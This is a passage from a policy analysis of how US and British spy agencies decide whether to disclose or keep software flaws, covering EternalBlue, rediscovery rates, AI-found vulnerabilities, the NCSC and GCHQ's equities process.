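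The process starts when an agency learns of a newly discovered flaw that isn't publicly known. The agency sends a description to the VEP's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members. Any agency with an interest then has five business days to agree or object. If the agencies can't settle an objection among themselves, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which votes if it can't reach consensus.

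Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and represents both its spies and its defenders. No company, outside scientist or member of the public has a seat.

The charter lists four groups of considerations. The longest, on defence, covers how widely people use the product, how much access an attacker would need, how likely rivals are to find the flaw, how bad the damage would be, and whether enough users would install a fix to outweigh what attackers would learn from it. The second covers the flaw's value for spying, military operations and criminal investigations, and whether the agency has other ways to get the same information. Under the third and fourth, the board must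 consider how the government's relations with industry and with foreign partners would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

An agency that loses can contest the decision, which sends the case to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw should tell the manufacturer within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to restrict, the board reviews the case every year, and also within one business day of the government learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are using the flaw. The board can also choose an intermediate option, such as limiting how agencies may use the flaw or warning only selected organisations.

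The charter exempts flaws from the board's review if they are covered by agreements with partners or involved in sensitive operations, and a classified annex contains the details. According to Zero Day, the exemptions include flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws that a foreign government shared under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are. Exempting purchases leaves a large gap, because a seller who insists on secrecy probably wants to sell the same flaw to someone else. The flaws most likely to have other owners may therefore escape review.

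The NSA's role as secretariat does not give it control over the result. Agencies whose main interest is defence could outvote the intelligence agencies, but nobody outside the government knows how often they do, as an aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zetter. The agency that finds a flaw also usually knows the most about it. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubted that any agency could judge the risk well. She said even Microsoft struggled to do so, because other firms build its code into medical devices and bank machines without its knowledge.

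Congress has put only the reporting requirements into law, so any president can change the rest of the process, although the administration has to notify the congressional intelligence committees. The PATCH Act, a 2017 bill that did not pass, would have made the review board permanent, with Homeland Security as its chair.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Nakashima and Timberg reported that NSA officials had discussed whether the SMB flaw was too dangerous to keep, but they kept it. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools, and in January 2017 it advertised a set for Windows. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft cancelled its regular February release of fixes and issued one for the SMB flaw on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

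WannaCry began to spread on 12 May. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it used EternalBlue to spread. It encrypted the files on each machine and demanded about $300 in bitcoin. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, limited the damage. He noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address before it did anything else, and when he registered the address, most copies of the worm shut down.

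In October 2017 the UK National Audit Office reported that the attack had affected at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The worm locked 37 of them out of their devices, and another 44 suffered disruption, in some cases because they disconnected their systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 general practices. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true total was over 19,000. Hospitals in five areas could not treat some emergency patients, who had to travel further.

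NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. It spread inside company networks with EternalBlue and a related NSA tool. It also stole passwords from each infected computer and used them to spread, so a single unpatched machine could endanger a network of patched ones. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, and the worldwide damage was about $10 billion by a White House estimate.

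The NSA's decision to keep the flaw, the theft and the unpatched computers all contributed to this harm. Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told organisations in March and again in April to install it. The National Audit Office found that all the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows and could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps. Most were running Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they didn't need to buy anything new.

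The theft made the attacks much easier because the Shadow Brokers released a tested, reliable tool that people with modest skills could add to their own programs. This was a failure to guard a secret, and the NSA could have kept the flaw and guarded the tool better. But an agency that keeps a flaw also takes on responsibility for guarding the secret, so p should include the chance of theft from the start.

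Keeping the flaw secret was itself harmful. If the NSA had reported it in 2012, Microsoft would have fixed it while Windows XP was still receiving free updates, which ended in April 2014. Owners would then have had about five years, rather than two months, to install the fix or replace their machines. The NSA's defenders can reply that attackers might have built a worm by studying the fix, whenever it was released. Something similar happened in 2008, when the Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. But attackers releasing a worm in 2012 or 2013 would not have had a finished NSA tool to copy.

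A rival can also learn about a flaw by watching an agency use it, so each use adds a little to p. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it called Buckeye, which the US government has linked to China, had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. One of the flaws Buckeye exploited was closely related to the one EternalBlue used, and Microsoft fixed both in the same update. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tools from traffic it captured during an NSA attack.

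### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often independent researchers find the same flaw. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the US military, obtained records of more than 200 zero-day flaws and the tools for exploiting them. One private group had collected these between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. About 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile became public within a year because someone else had found them.

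In *Taking Stock* (2017), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rate, with people independently rediscovering 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and counted those that more than one person had reported.

The gap looks small until the years add up. If the chance of rediscovery is r each year, a flaw escapes for n years with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance that someone has found it by then is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. EternalBlue's flaw stayed secret for at least five years:

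- At RAND's rate, 1 − 0.943⁵ gives about 25%.
- At 15% a year, 1 − 0.85⁵ gives about 56%.
- At 20% a year, 1 − 0.80⁵ gives about 67%.

An agency that kept 100 flaws for five years would therefore expect others to find about 25 of them on RAND's figures, or between 56 and 67 on the Harvard figures. This assumes the same risk every year, which is unlikely because easy flaws tend to be found early, leaving the harder ones. Manufacturers also sometimes remove a flaw by accident when they rewrite a program, and its discovery after that does little harm.

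Neither study sampled the flaws that the NSA holds. RAND's flaws came from skilled specialists who needed tools that would last, so they resemble an intelligence agency's stockpile more closely than the other study's do. But RAND could count a rediscovery only when it became public, so its figures would miss the most important case, in which a foreign spy service finds a flaw and keeps it secret. RAND's rate is therefore probably too low, even for the flaws it studied.

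The Harvard data came from the public lists on which developers track bugs. Those lists contain many flaws that are easy to find, and company rewards may draw several researchers to the same place at once. Both biases raise the measured rate of rediscovery. But developers usually fix a flaw soon after the first report, which lowers the rate by leaving less time for a second. The Harvard rate is more useful for flaws in popular programs that many people are searching. The board should want a separate estimate for each flaw, because either average could mislead it badly in a particular case.

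### The only official count

The government has data that could improve these estimates, but it publishes almost none of it. In the *Zero Day* article, Zetter noted that officials had long claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws that went through review, but had not given the numbers behind the claim. The first number came in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document that Senator Wyden released as the Biden administration was ending. It shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had decided on in an earlier year and then reconsidered.

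The document does not give the number of flaws retained, so it cannot confirm the 90% claim. Agencies would have disclosed 91% of the total if they kept 4 flaws that year, but only 9% if they kept 390. Counting flaws that were exempt from review would make the true share disclosed smaller. The count also ignores severity, and an agency could disclose many minor flaws while keeping the few that would give access to millions of computers.

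The ten reconsidered flaws offer a small clue about the stockpile. If the board discloses 90% of new submissions, 29 disclosures would imply that it retained only about 3 in the same year. At that rate, it would take more than three years to accumulate ten. The board may have been clearing a backlog, earlier years may have had many more submissions, or the usual share disclosed may be lower than 90%. Moussouris pointed out that the board must have decided at least once that each of the ten was worth keeping. The public does not know why the board changed its mind. If agencies had learned that someone else was exploiting the flaws, those cases would be direct evidence about p.

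Congress also asked how many of the disclosed flaws manufacturers had fixed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence answered that the number was "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This gap is bad for the risk work as well as for openness, because a board that weighs the benefit of disclosure needs to know whether disclosure leads to a fix. The law required public figures going back to 2018, but when Zetter wrote, the office had released only the 2023 appendix, and no later one seems to have come out since. The intelligence committees receive a classified report with more numbers, but Wyden's office still considered it insufficient for oversight.

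### Whether to separate the NSA's defenders from its spies

In December 2013, President Obama's Review Group had made a more drastic proposal, to turn the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group's members included Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, so the proposal did not come from opponents of spying. They thought that one organisation could not easily handle both spying and defence, and that companies would be more willing to work with defenders who did not report to the head of a spy agency. The group also recommended that the government use a zero-day only in rare cases, for a short time, and with approval from senior officials at several agencies.

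Obama did not carry out the separation. In February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, instead announced a reorganisation called NSA21, which merged the defensive directorate with the one for signals intelligence. He gave the usual reason for pairing the two missions, that the work is closely related. But the defenders lost a separate chief who could argue for disclosure inside the agency, and some former officials feared that the much larger spying side would dominate.

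The NSA partly reversed course in October 2019, when it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger. The directorate remained inside the NSA and drew on its foreign intelligence, but it communicated publicly and had a duty to help defend companies as well as government. On 14 January 2020 Microsoft fixed a flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital certificates, listed in the standard public catalogue as CVE-2020-0601, and publicly credited the NSA with reporting it. The NSA had reported flaws to Microsoft before, but it had never accepted credit in this way.

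The flaw involved the same algebra as Dual_EC. A certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites and software, may have a public key Q = dG, where G is a standard point on an elliptic curve and d is the company's secret. Windows checked that a certificate used the right Q but not that it used the standard G. A forger could therefore specify Q in place of G. The matching secret would then be 1, because Q = 1 × Q, and the forger could sign malicious software as though a trusted company had produced it.

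A spy agency could have used the flaw to disguise its own programs as legitimate updates, so the NSA gave up a valuable tool by disclosing it. The disclosure is good evidence that the agency will sometimes choose defence when a flaw threatens the systems its own government relies on, but not of how often it does so, because the NSA decides which disclosures to publicise. No one has tested the Review Group's alternative in the United States. GCHQ, which has the same two missions, runs its own equities process.

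### AI systems that find flaws in bulk

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Those organisations used it to search important software for flaws under Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that the project produced more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Not all of these reached the public catalogue of flaws, but Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that new entries in the catalogue rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

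The VEP was designed to handle far fewer flaws. Its deadlines are realistic only if officials from ten agencies can read about each flaw and argue over the difficult ones. Most flaws found with AI never reach those officials, because companies find the flaws and report them directly. The added workload depends on how many flaws the government's own agencies find with the same models, which is secret. The NSA is using Mythos for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. An agency that went from dozens of new flaws a year to thousands would have to simplify the review, probably by applying a default rule to whole classes of flaw. Healey had already warned Zetter that a new administration could change the default from disclosing flaws to keeping them.

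AI has probably also raised p. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In another case, a researcher had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared fixes, but others independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours. These are anecdotes, and a flaw that lets people take goods from an online shop for free is much easier to find than one inside Windows. Nobody has yet repeated the RAND or Harvard study with data from after these models appeared.

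Even so, if others found the same flaws at a much higher rate, the VEP's annual reviews would come too late for many of them. At 5.7% a year, others find about one retained flaw in 18 before the board's first annual review. At a hypothetical 50%, they would find half.

Any single flaw may also be less valuable to keep than it was, because an agency that can find a replacement in days gives up less by reporting it. This and faster rediscovery both favour disclosure. The argument against disclosure is that software makers can no longer keep up with the reports they already have. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's public tally from June, which showed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects and 97 fixed. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, adds that several volunteers who maintain such projects had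 asked Anthropic to slow down.

Once a fix comes out, attackers can learn from it faster than before. Anand used a language model to turn a published fix for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. Aspen Digital reports that organisations take a median of 43 days to fully deal with flaws that CISA lists as under attack, up from 32. Disclosure therefore protects people less quickly than the people who wrote the VEP could have hoped. That is a reason to get fixes installed sooner, but a weak reason to keep the worst flaws secret, because any manufacturer should prioritise a flaw that would give the NSA access to millions of machines.

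The delay in installing fixes also makes the VEP less relevant, because the process covers only flaws that are not publicly known. If half the world is slow to update, an agency or a criminal can break into many computers through flaws that manufacturers have already fixed, and the agency does not need an equities board's approval. Google researchers whose work was described by Help Net Security thought that most of the recent growth in attacks came from such known flaws. Attacks using zero-days also grew, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026.

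So far, attackers have used only a small fraction of the flaws AI has found. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-found flaws in the first half of the year, with confirmed attacks on 14. That rate, 1.3%, was about the same as the usual rate for all flaws in VulnCheck's data. Google's overall rate was lower, at 0.23%, but both figures suggest that finding many flaws need not lead to many attacks.

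AI can change how serious a flaw looks, which is a harder problem for an equities board. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in October that his team had used an AI model to turn a minor flaw that could only crash a program into one that let an attacker run commands. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* also quotes him as saying that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", but his team's result makes it harder to know which ones. A board that kept a flaw secret because it seemed to threaten few people might have to reconsider whenever a better model came out.

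The Trump administration's main response was a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, created under the June 2026 executive order. It collects flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps arrange fixes. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) manage it together. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises for it were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

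Gold Eagle also raises the equities problem again in a new form. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, and a company that submits a flaw would want to know whether the agency may use it until the fix is ready. The 2017 charter is ambiguous about whether it covers such submissions. In one place it applies to flaws of which the government "obtains knowledge", which would seem to include them, but in another it refers to flaws "discovered by" the government, which would seem to exclude them. In May, 35 members of the House of Representatives had asked the White House for rules on which sensitive AI findings the government should publish, which it should share only with trusted defenders, and which should stay inside the government, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*.

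In November a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged a national effort to use AI to find and fix software flaws, involving companies, NIST and CISA. The senators addressed it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the administration's task force on advanced AI. They wrote that finding vulnerabilities was not enough and that organisations needed to install the fixes. His office reported for fiscal 2023 that it did not know how many of the government's own disclosures had led to a fix.

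## Britain's National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ

Obama's Review Group wanted to move the NSA's cyber-defence staff out of the agency. Britain did the opposite in 2016, when it gathered cyber-defence teams from across government and put them inside GCHQ as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It has since published measured results for much of its work, and it told Microsoft about a Windows flaw about as dangerous as the one EternalBlue exploited. The NCSC is probably the best evidence for housing public protection in a spy agency, especially because GCHQ had so little experience of communicating with the public.

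### Twenty-seven years of silence about public-key encryption

In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked in GCHQ's defensive arm, wrote an internal report on the problem of delivering secret keys. Armies and embassies had long needed to get a key to the recipient before they could exchange secret messages. Ellis argued that the recipient could instead publish one key for locking messages and keep another private for unlocking them. He showed that this was possible in principle but could not find the mathematics to do it.

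Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, devised a public-key encryption scheme in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. The sender turns the message into a number M, raises it to the power n and sends the remainder after dividing by n. Recovering M requires p and q, and nobody knows a practical way to find them from n on an ordinary computer if they are large enough.

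In a toy example with p = 3 and q = 5, the sender encrypts the message 2 by calculating 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and dividing it by 15, which leaves a remainder of 8. The recipient uses her two primes to calculate that she needs the remainders when 8³, or 512, is divided by 5 and when 8 is divided by 3. Both remainders are 2. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 in both divisions is 2, the original message.

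In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people could agree on a shared key over an open line. GCHQ told the NSA about these discoveries but published none of them. Computers were still slow, and GCHQ's chief scientist, Ralph Benjamin, later recalled thinking the idea mattered most for military use.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, along with the key exchange that Williamson had already found. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's scheme. GCHQ disclosed its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then, online shops were using the academics' versions to take payments.

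Until 1976 GCHQ could argue that secrecy kept a useful tool from hostile governments. After that, any foreign government could read the American papers, so the next 21 years of secrecy protected very little. The academics also saw a use that was missing from the GCHQ papers, the digital signature, which proves who wrote a message. A few cleared experts had made one of the century's great discoveries in cryptography, but their agency had not seen how much it would matter to civilians.

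### Why ministers chose GCHQ

The fullest insider account of the centre's creation is *Organising a Government for Cyber* (Hannigan, 2019), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. Robert Hannigan was GCHQ's director when the centre was created, so he is defending his own decision, but he is candid about what came before it. Some 15 departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role in cybersecurity, and few of their staff had deep technical skills. Companies did not know whose advice to follow. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, complained about this to Hannigan and to the chancellor, George Osborne.

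The best defensive experts worked in the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), where Ellis had written his report. But CESG had a mixed reputation with the departments it advised, and many GCHQ staff regarded a posting there as a step backwards or downwards. This account from a former head of GCHQ confirms what critics of the double mission have long suspected, that spies look down on defenders.

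The new centre absorbed CESG and three smaller groups:

- the Centre for Cyber Assessment, which judged threats for ministers and was already based at GCHQ
- CERT-UK, the national team for responding to computer emergencies, which had existed only since 2014
- the cyber staff of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, part of the domestic security service MI5

The centre's first chief executive, Ciaran Martin, was a career civil servant who already ran GCHQ's cyber work. He sat on GCHQ's board and reported to its director. By early 2019 the centre had about 740 staff.

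Ministers thought GCHQ was the obvious choice. Many departments came to the meetings held after serious attacks, but most of the questions went to GCHQ. The government had assumed that open bodies such as CERT-UK could handle most incidents and call on GCHQ for the worst. In practice, Hannigan writes, GCHQ was both detecting and fighting off a growing number of sophisticated attacks. It had secret data that a civilian body could not easily obtain, and foreign intelligence services were more willing to share their data with GCHQ than with a new civil service office. Merging the teams would also give companies a single public source of advice.

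The argument about skills is partly circular. Nearly 60% of the £650 million cybersecurity programme that began in 2010 had gone to GCHQ, and a civilian agency with that money might have built its own expertise. But that would have taken years, and the secret data would still have been at GCHQ.

The government considered putting the existing teams in one building while their departments kept control of them, as Australia did at the time. Many departments liked this plan because they would lose nothing, but ministers wanted more. Australia later adopted the British approach by putting its own centre wholly under its signals intelligence agency in July 2018.

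GCHQ also resisted making the centre a regulator, arguing that companies would share less with an organisation that could punish them. The police stayed outside the centre because British police and prosecutors are independent of ministers, although the National Crime Agency works closely with it. Hannigan pays much less attention to the option of a fully civilian agency, with one sentence on the European countries that keep civilian and intelligence bodies apart.

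Some officials feared that companies would avoid a centre inside GCHQ after the Snowden leaks. Hannigan replies that industry was "universally in favour" of a solution based on deep expertise. He offers no survey, but companies did later lend staff to the centre under a scheme called Industry 100. The seconded staff worked alongside the centre's officials in a new office building in central London, where most of the work was unclassified. In 2020 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised GCHQ for putting location ahead of cost when it chose the site.

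### The results of Active Cyber Defence

The centre's most measurable work is Active Cyber Defence, a programme of automatic protections that spare ordinary users from having to spot every fraud. Despite its name, it does not involve hacking back at attackers. Ian Levy, who became the centre's technical director, drew up the list of protections after Hannigan and Martin asked him what would make the country safer. In February 2018 he published a long assessment of the programme's first year.

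One service finds phishing sites, which imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money, and asks their hosting companies to take them down. In 2017 it removed 18,067 sites that posed as part of the British government. The median time such a site stayed up fell from 42 hours to 10. The service also removed 121,479 phishing sites of all kinds hosted in Britain, and the country's share of the world's phishing sites fell from 5.5% to 2.9%.

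Hannigan warns that phishing grew by an estimated 50% worldwide in the same year. Even so, the number of phishing sites hosted in Britain probably fell. If the world total rose from 100 to 150, Britain's part fell by roughly a fifth, from 5.5 to about 4.4. Many of the criminals may have moved to hosts in other countries. The government had expected such moves, since its strategy was to make Britain a harder target than its neighbours and hope that they would improve their own defences.

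Another measure targeted forged email through a standard called DMARC, which lets an organisation instruct other mail servers to reject messages that falsely use its address. After government departments began using it, mail servers stopped 30.3 million forged messages in one month. The centre also built a filter that blocks public-sector staff from known harmful websites. Extending the filter to the public might have looked like censorship, so the plan was to offer it through internet providers and let anyone opt out, but by 2019 only government was using the filter.

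Levy's figures compare Britain before and after, without a similar country as a control, and the centre collected them itself. But he published his method with the numbers, so outsiders could challenge them. In March 2019 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, accepted the basic result and said Britain's share of phishing had fallen from 5.3% to 2.2% over two years.

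The auditors were less satisfied with the wider cybersecurity programme, which the Cabinet Office ran and which paid for much of the centre's work. More than a third of its planned funding for the first two years, £169 million, had gone to other national security work such as counter-terrorism, some of it as loans. In June 2019 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the programme had begun without a business case and that the evidence for its results was weak. These failings were not the centre's, but money for cyber defence is easier to divert to counter-terrorism when both come under national security.

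Hannigan also reports that many of the centre's users found its guidance too general to act on, and that some companies doubted it would pass threat information back to them quickly enough to be useful. The centre depended heavily on a few experts, including Levy.

### Huawei's software and the BlueKeep flaw

Before the centre existed, GCHQ had become responsible for inspecting equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. BT, the largest British telephone company, had chosen the equipment for its network, and the government worried that China might use it for spying or sabotage. From 2010 Huawei paid for a laboratory in England, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where staff vetted by GCHQ examined its products. In 2013 the Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the arrangement as too dependent on Huawei, and the government created an oversight board the next year.

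The NCSC's chief executive chaired the HCSEC Oversight Board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government and the telephone companies. The board's annual reports were reassuring for several years, but in 2018 it said it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control.

The main difficulty was establishing binary equivalence, meaning that the program installed on telephone networks matched the source code the laboratory had read. Inspectors had to translate the source code, which people write, into the binary code that machines run, then compare the result with the installed program. Huawei's methods for building software were so untidy that this often did not work, which left inspectors unsure whether they had read the code that was running.

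The next report, in March 2019, was harsher and more specific. One product for mobile phone masts contained 70 full copies of four versions of the encryption library OpenSSL, and 304 partial copies. To repair a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's engineers would have to find and fix every affected copy. The board concluded that Huawei had made no material progress on the earlier problems. It blamed bad engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

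This was good public risk work because the board gave enough detail for other engineers to judge the claim, and its conclusion suited neither Huawei nor the American officials who wanted evidence of Chinese sabotage. GCHQ's secrecy rules did not prevent the publication of unwelcome findings about a company whose equipment was already in British networks. Acting on the findings was harder because, as Hannigan notes, the government had few sanctions short of declaring the company untrustworthy. He also notes that no country has enough experts to inspect every supplier this way. When ministers ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks in July 2020, the immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut off its supply of chips.

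In May 2019 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw, later nicknamed BlueKeep, and credited the NCSC with reporting it. The flaw was in Remote Desktop, which lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere. An attacker could make Windows open a second copy of a Remote Desktop channel that it reserves for its own use. When that copy closed, Windows freed a piece of memory but kept using it, and the attacker could fill that memory with commands.

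An attacker could exploit the flaw without a password, and a worm could have spread through it, as WannaCry had spread through the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Microsoft thought the flaw serious enough to make fixes even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Researchers found close to a million vulnerable computers on the open internet. Criminals later used the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but no destructive worm followed.

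GCHQ reported the BlueKeep flaw, and eight months later the NSA reported the Windows certificate flaw. These reports show that a spy agency sometimes puts defence first. The public does not know how long GCHQ had known about BlueKeep before reporting it, or what other flaws it was keeping secret.

### How GCHQ decides which flaws to report

Six months earlier, on 29 November 2018, GCHQ (2018) had published the rules for such decisions and said that it did not disclose every flaw it found. According to Tech Monitor, GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit". Officials weigh how easily the flaw can be fixed, how much the intelligence agencies need it, and how much harm it could do to Britain and its allies if someone else used it.

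Each case starts with the Equities Technical Panel, a group of specialists from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC. Difficult cases go to GCHQ's Equity Board, chaired by a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC. Above the board is the Equities Oversight Committee, led by the NCSC's chief executive, who makes the final decision on cases that reach it. In exceptional cases, the chief executive can refer a decision to GCHQ's director and then to the foreign secretary. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that officials review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

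GCHQ's review excludes flaws that a partner such as the NSA has already considered under its own process and then shared. It also excludes flaws in software that the manufacturer no longer supports, on the assumption that nobody would fix them. The BlueKeep flaw weakens that assumption, because Microsoft considered it dangerous enough to fix in Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Hospitals and factories often run old software for years, so this exclusion leaves out some of the people least able to protect themselves.

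| | United States, 2017 charter | Britain, 2018 process |
|---|---|---|
| Test for keeping a flaw | A demonstrable, overriding interest in using it | A clear and overriding national security benefit |
| Who runs the process | The NSA, as secretariat | GCHQ |
| Who decides | A board from ten departments and agencies, by vote if necessary | Intelligence specialists, then GCHQ's board, then the NCSC's chief executive |
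| Civilian departments | Permanent seats for several, including Commerce and Treasury | Invited "as required" |
| Further appeal | National Security Council | GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary, in exceptional cases |
| Review of flaws kept | Every year, and at once if criminals or adversaries use the flaw | Within twelve months, or sooner on new evidence |
| Flaws shared by partners | Can be exempt | Exempt if the partner has already considered them |
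| Public figures | Required by law, but only one year published | None required |
| Outside checks | Classified reports to congressional committees | Inspection by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner |

SecurityWeek thought the most important difference was the role of the centre's chief executive, and compared it to giving the FBI the key role in the American process. That comparison overstates the chief executive's independence, because the FBI is separate from the NSA, whereas the NCSC's chief executive works for GCHQ's director. A closer American equivalent would be to let the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate decide. That would still favour defence more than the American rules do, as they give no defender the final decision.

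Britain's process consults a narrower range of people than the American one. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, welcomed the publication but objected that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence agencies. It wanted seats for industry and campaign groups. The American board has no such seats either, but its members from Commerce and the Treasury have other interests to defend.

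The centre has a good argument for staying inside GCHQ. In a defence of the process quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, it argued that the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws if the centre were separate, but the centre would be less likely to see what they found or have a say in it. A law could give a separate centre a seat on the board, as the American rules do for Homeland Security. But the centre would then know only about the flaws the agencies submitted, while colleagues inside GCHQ may hear about a flaw much earlier.

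The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, provides a check that the Americans lack. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* records that the Commissioner's office observed an Equity Board meeting that year and planned to attend at least one more in 2020. An inspector at the meeting can see whether officials take defensive arguments seriously. But Britain has not published even a count of its disclosures, as the American report did with its 39, so the public has to trust the inspectors.

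### The silent participant

On the day GCHQ published its equities process, Levy and Crispin Robinson, GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis (code-breaking), published an essay about encrypted messages on the American website Lawfare. With end-to-end encryption, only the phones in a conversation have the keys needed to read the messages. The company that carries the messages cannot read them, but it usually runs the directory that tells each phone which keys belong to which people.

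Levy and Robinson proposed to use that directory. In a group chat, the sender's phone encrypts each message so that every listed participant can decrypt it. A company given a legal order could quietly add an investigator to the list and stop the other phones from showing that somebody had joined. The encryption would work as before, but the investigator could also read the messages. Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that once let police listen to a telephone line, and thought it better than weakening the encryption itself.

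In May 2019, 47 companies, campaign groups and security experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, replied in an open letter. They argued that people need to know both that their messages are encrypted and who they are talking to, and that the proposal would make apps show users false information about who was in a conversation. They also cited two of the essay's own principles, which called for transparency and for preserving trust between companies and their users.

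Levy and Robinson were right that their method did not change the mathematics of encryption, but the letter's argument about safety is stronger, because the change could not be confined to suspects. Many apps let two users compare codes to check that nobody has swapped or added a key, and the company would have to defeat that check too. It would have to put the software for hiding a participant on everyone's phone or send suspects a special version. Anyone who took over the company's directory, such as a foreign spy or a dishonest employee, could then use that software to hide a participant of their own. Something similar had already happened to Juniper's customers, when an intruder took over a suspected trapdoor by changing one number.

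Levy replied that the idea was hypothetical and meant to start a discussion. To its credit, GCHQ let two of its most senior technical staff set out a plan in enough detail for opponents to find its faults, which the NSA never did with Dual_EC. But Levy, one of the two, was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised the public on keeping messages safe.

### The order to Apple

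Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can also require a company to maintain the ability to hand over data in readable form, without publishing a proposal. This order, called a technical capability notice, needs a judicial commissioner's approval, and the company may not reveal it. Officials still need a warrant to read a particular person's data.

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple such a notice, and the *Washington Post* reported it on 7 February. Apple's Advanced Data Protection setting encrypts most of a user's iCloud storage so that even Apple cannot read it. Later in February Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users, and began a legal challenge soon afterwards.

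The case went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The BBC, nine other media organisations and five members of the US Congress were among those who wrote to the tribunal in favour of openness. In April 2025 the tribunal disclosed who the parties were and what the dispute was about. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty have brought their own claim (*PI Apple TCN Challenge*) challenging the secrecy and lawfulness of the notices.

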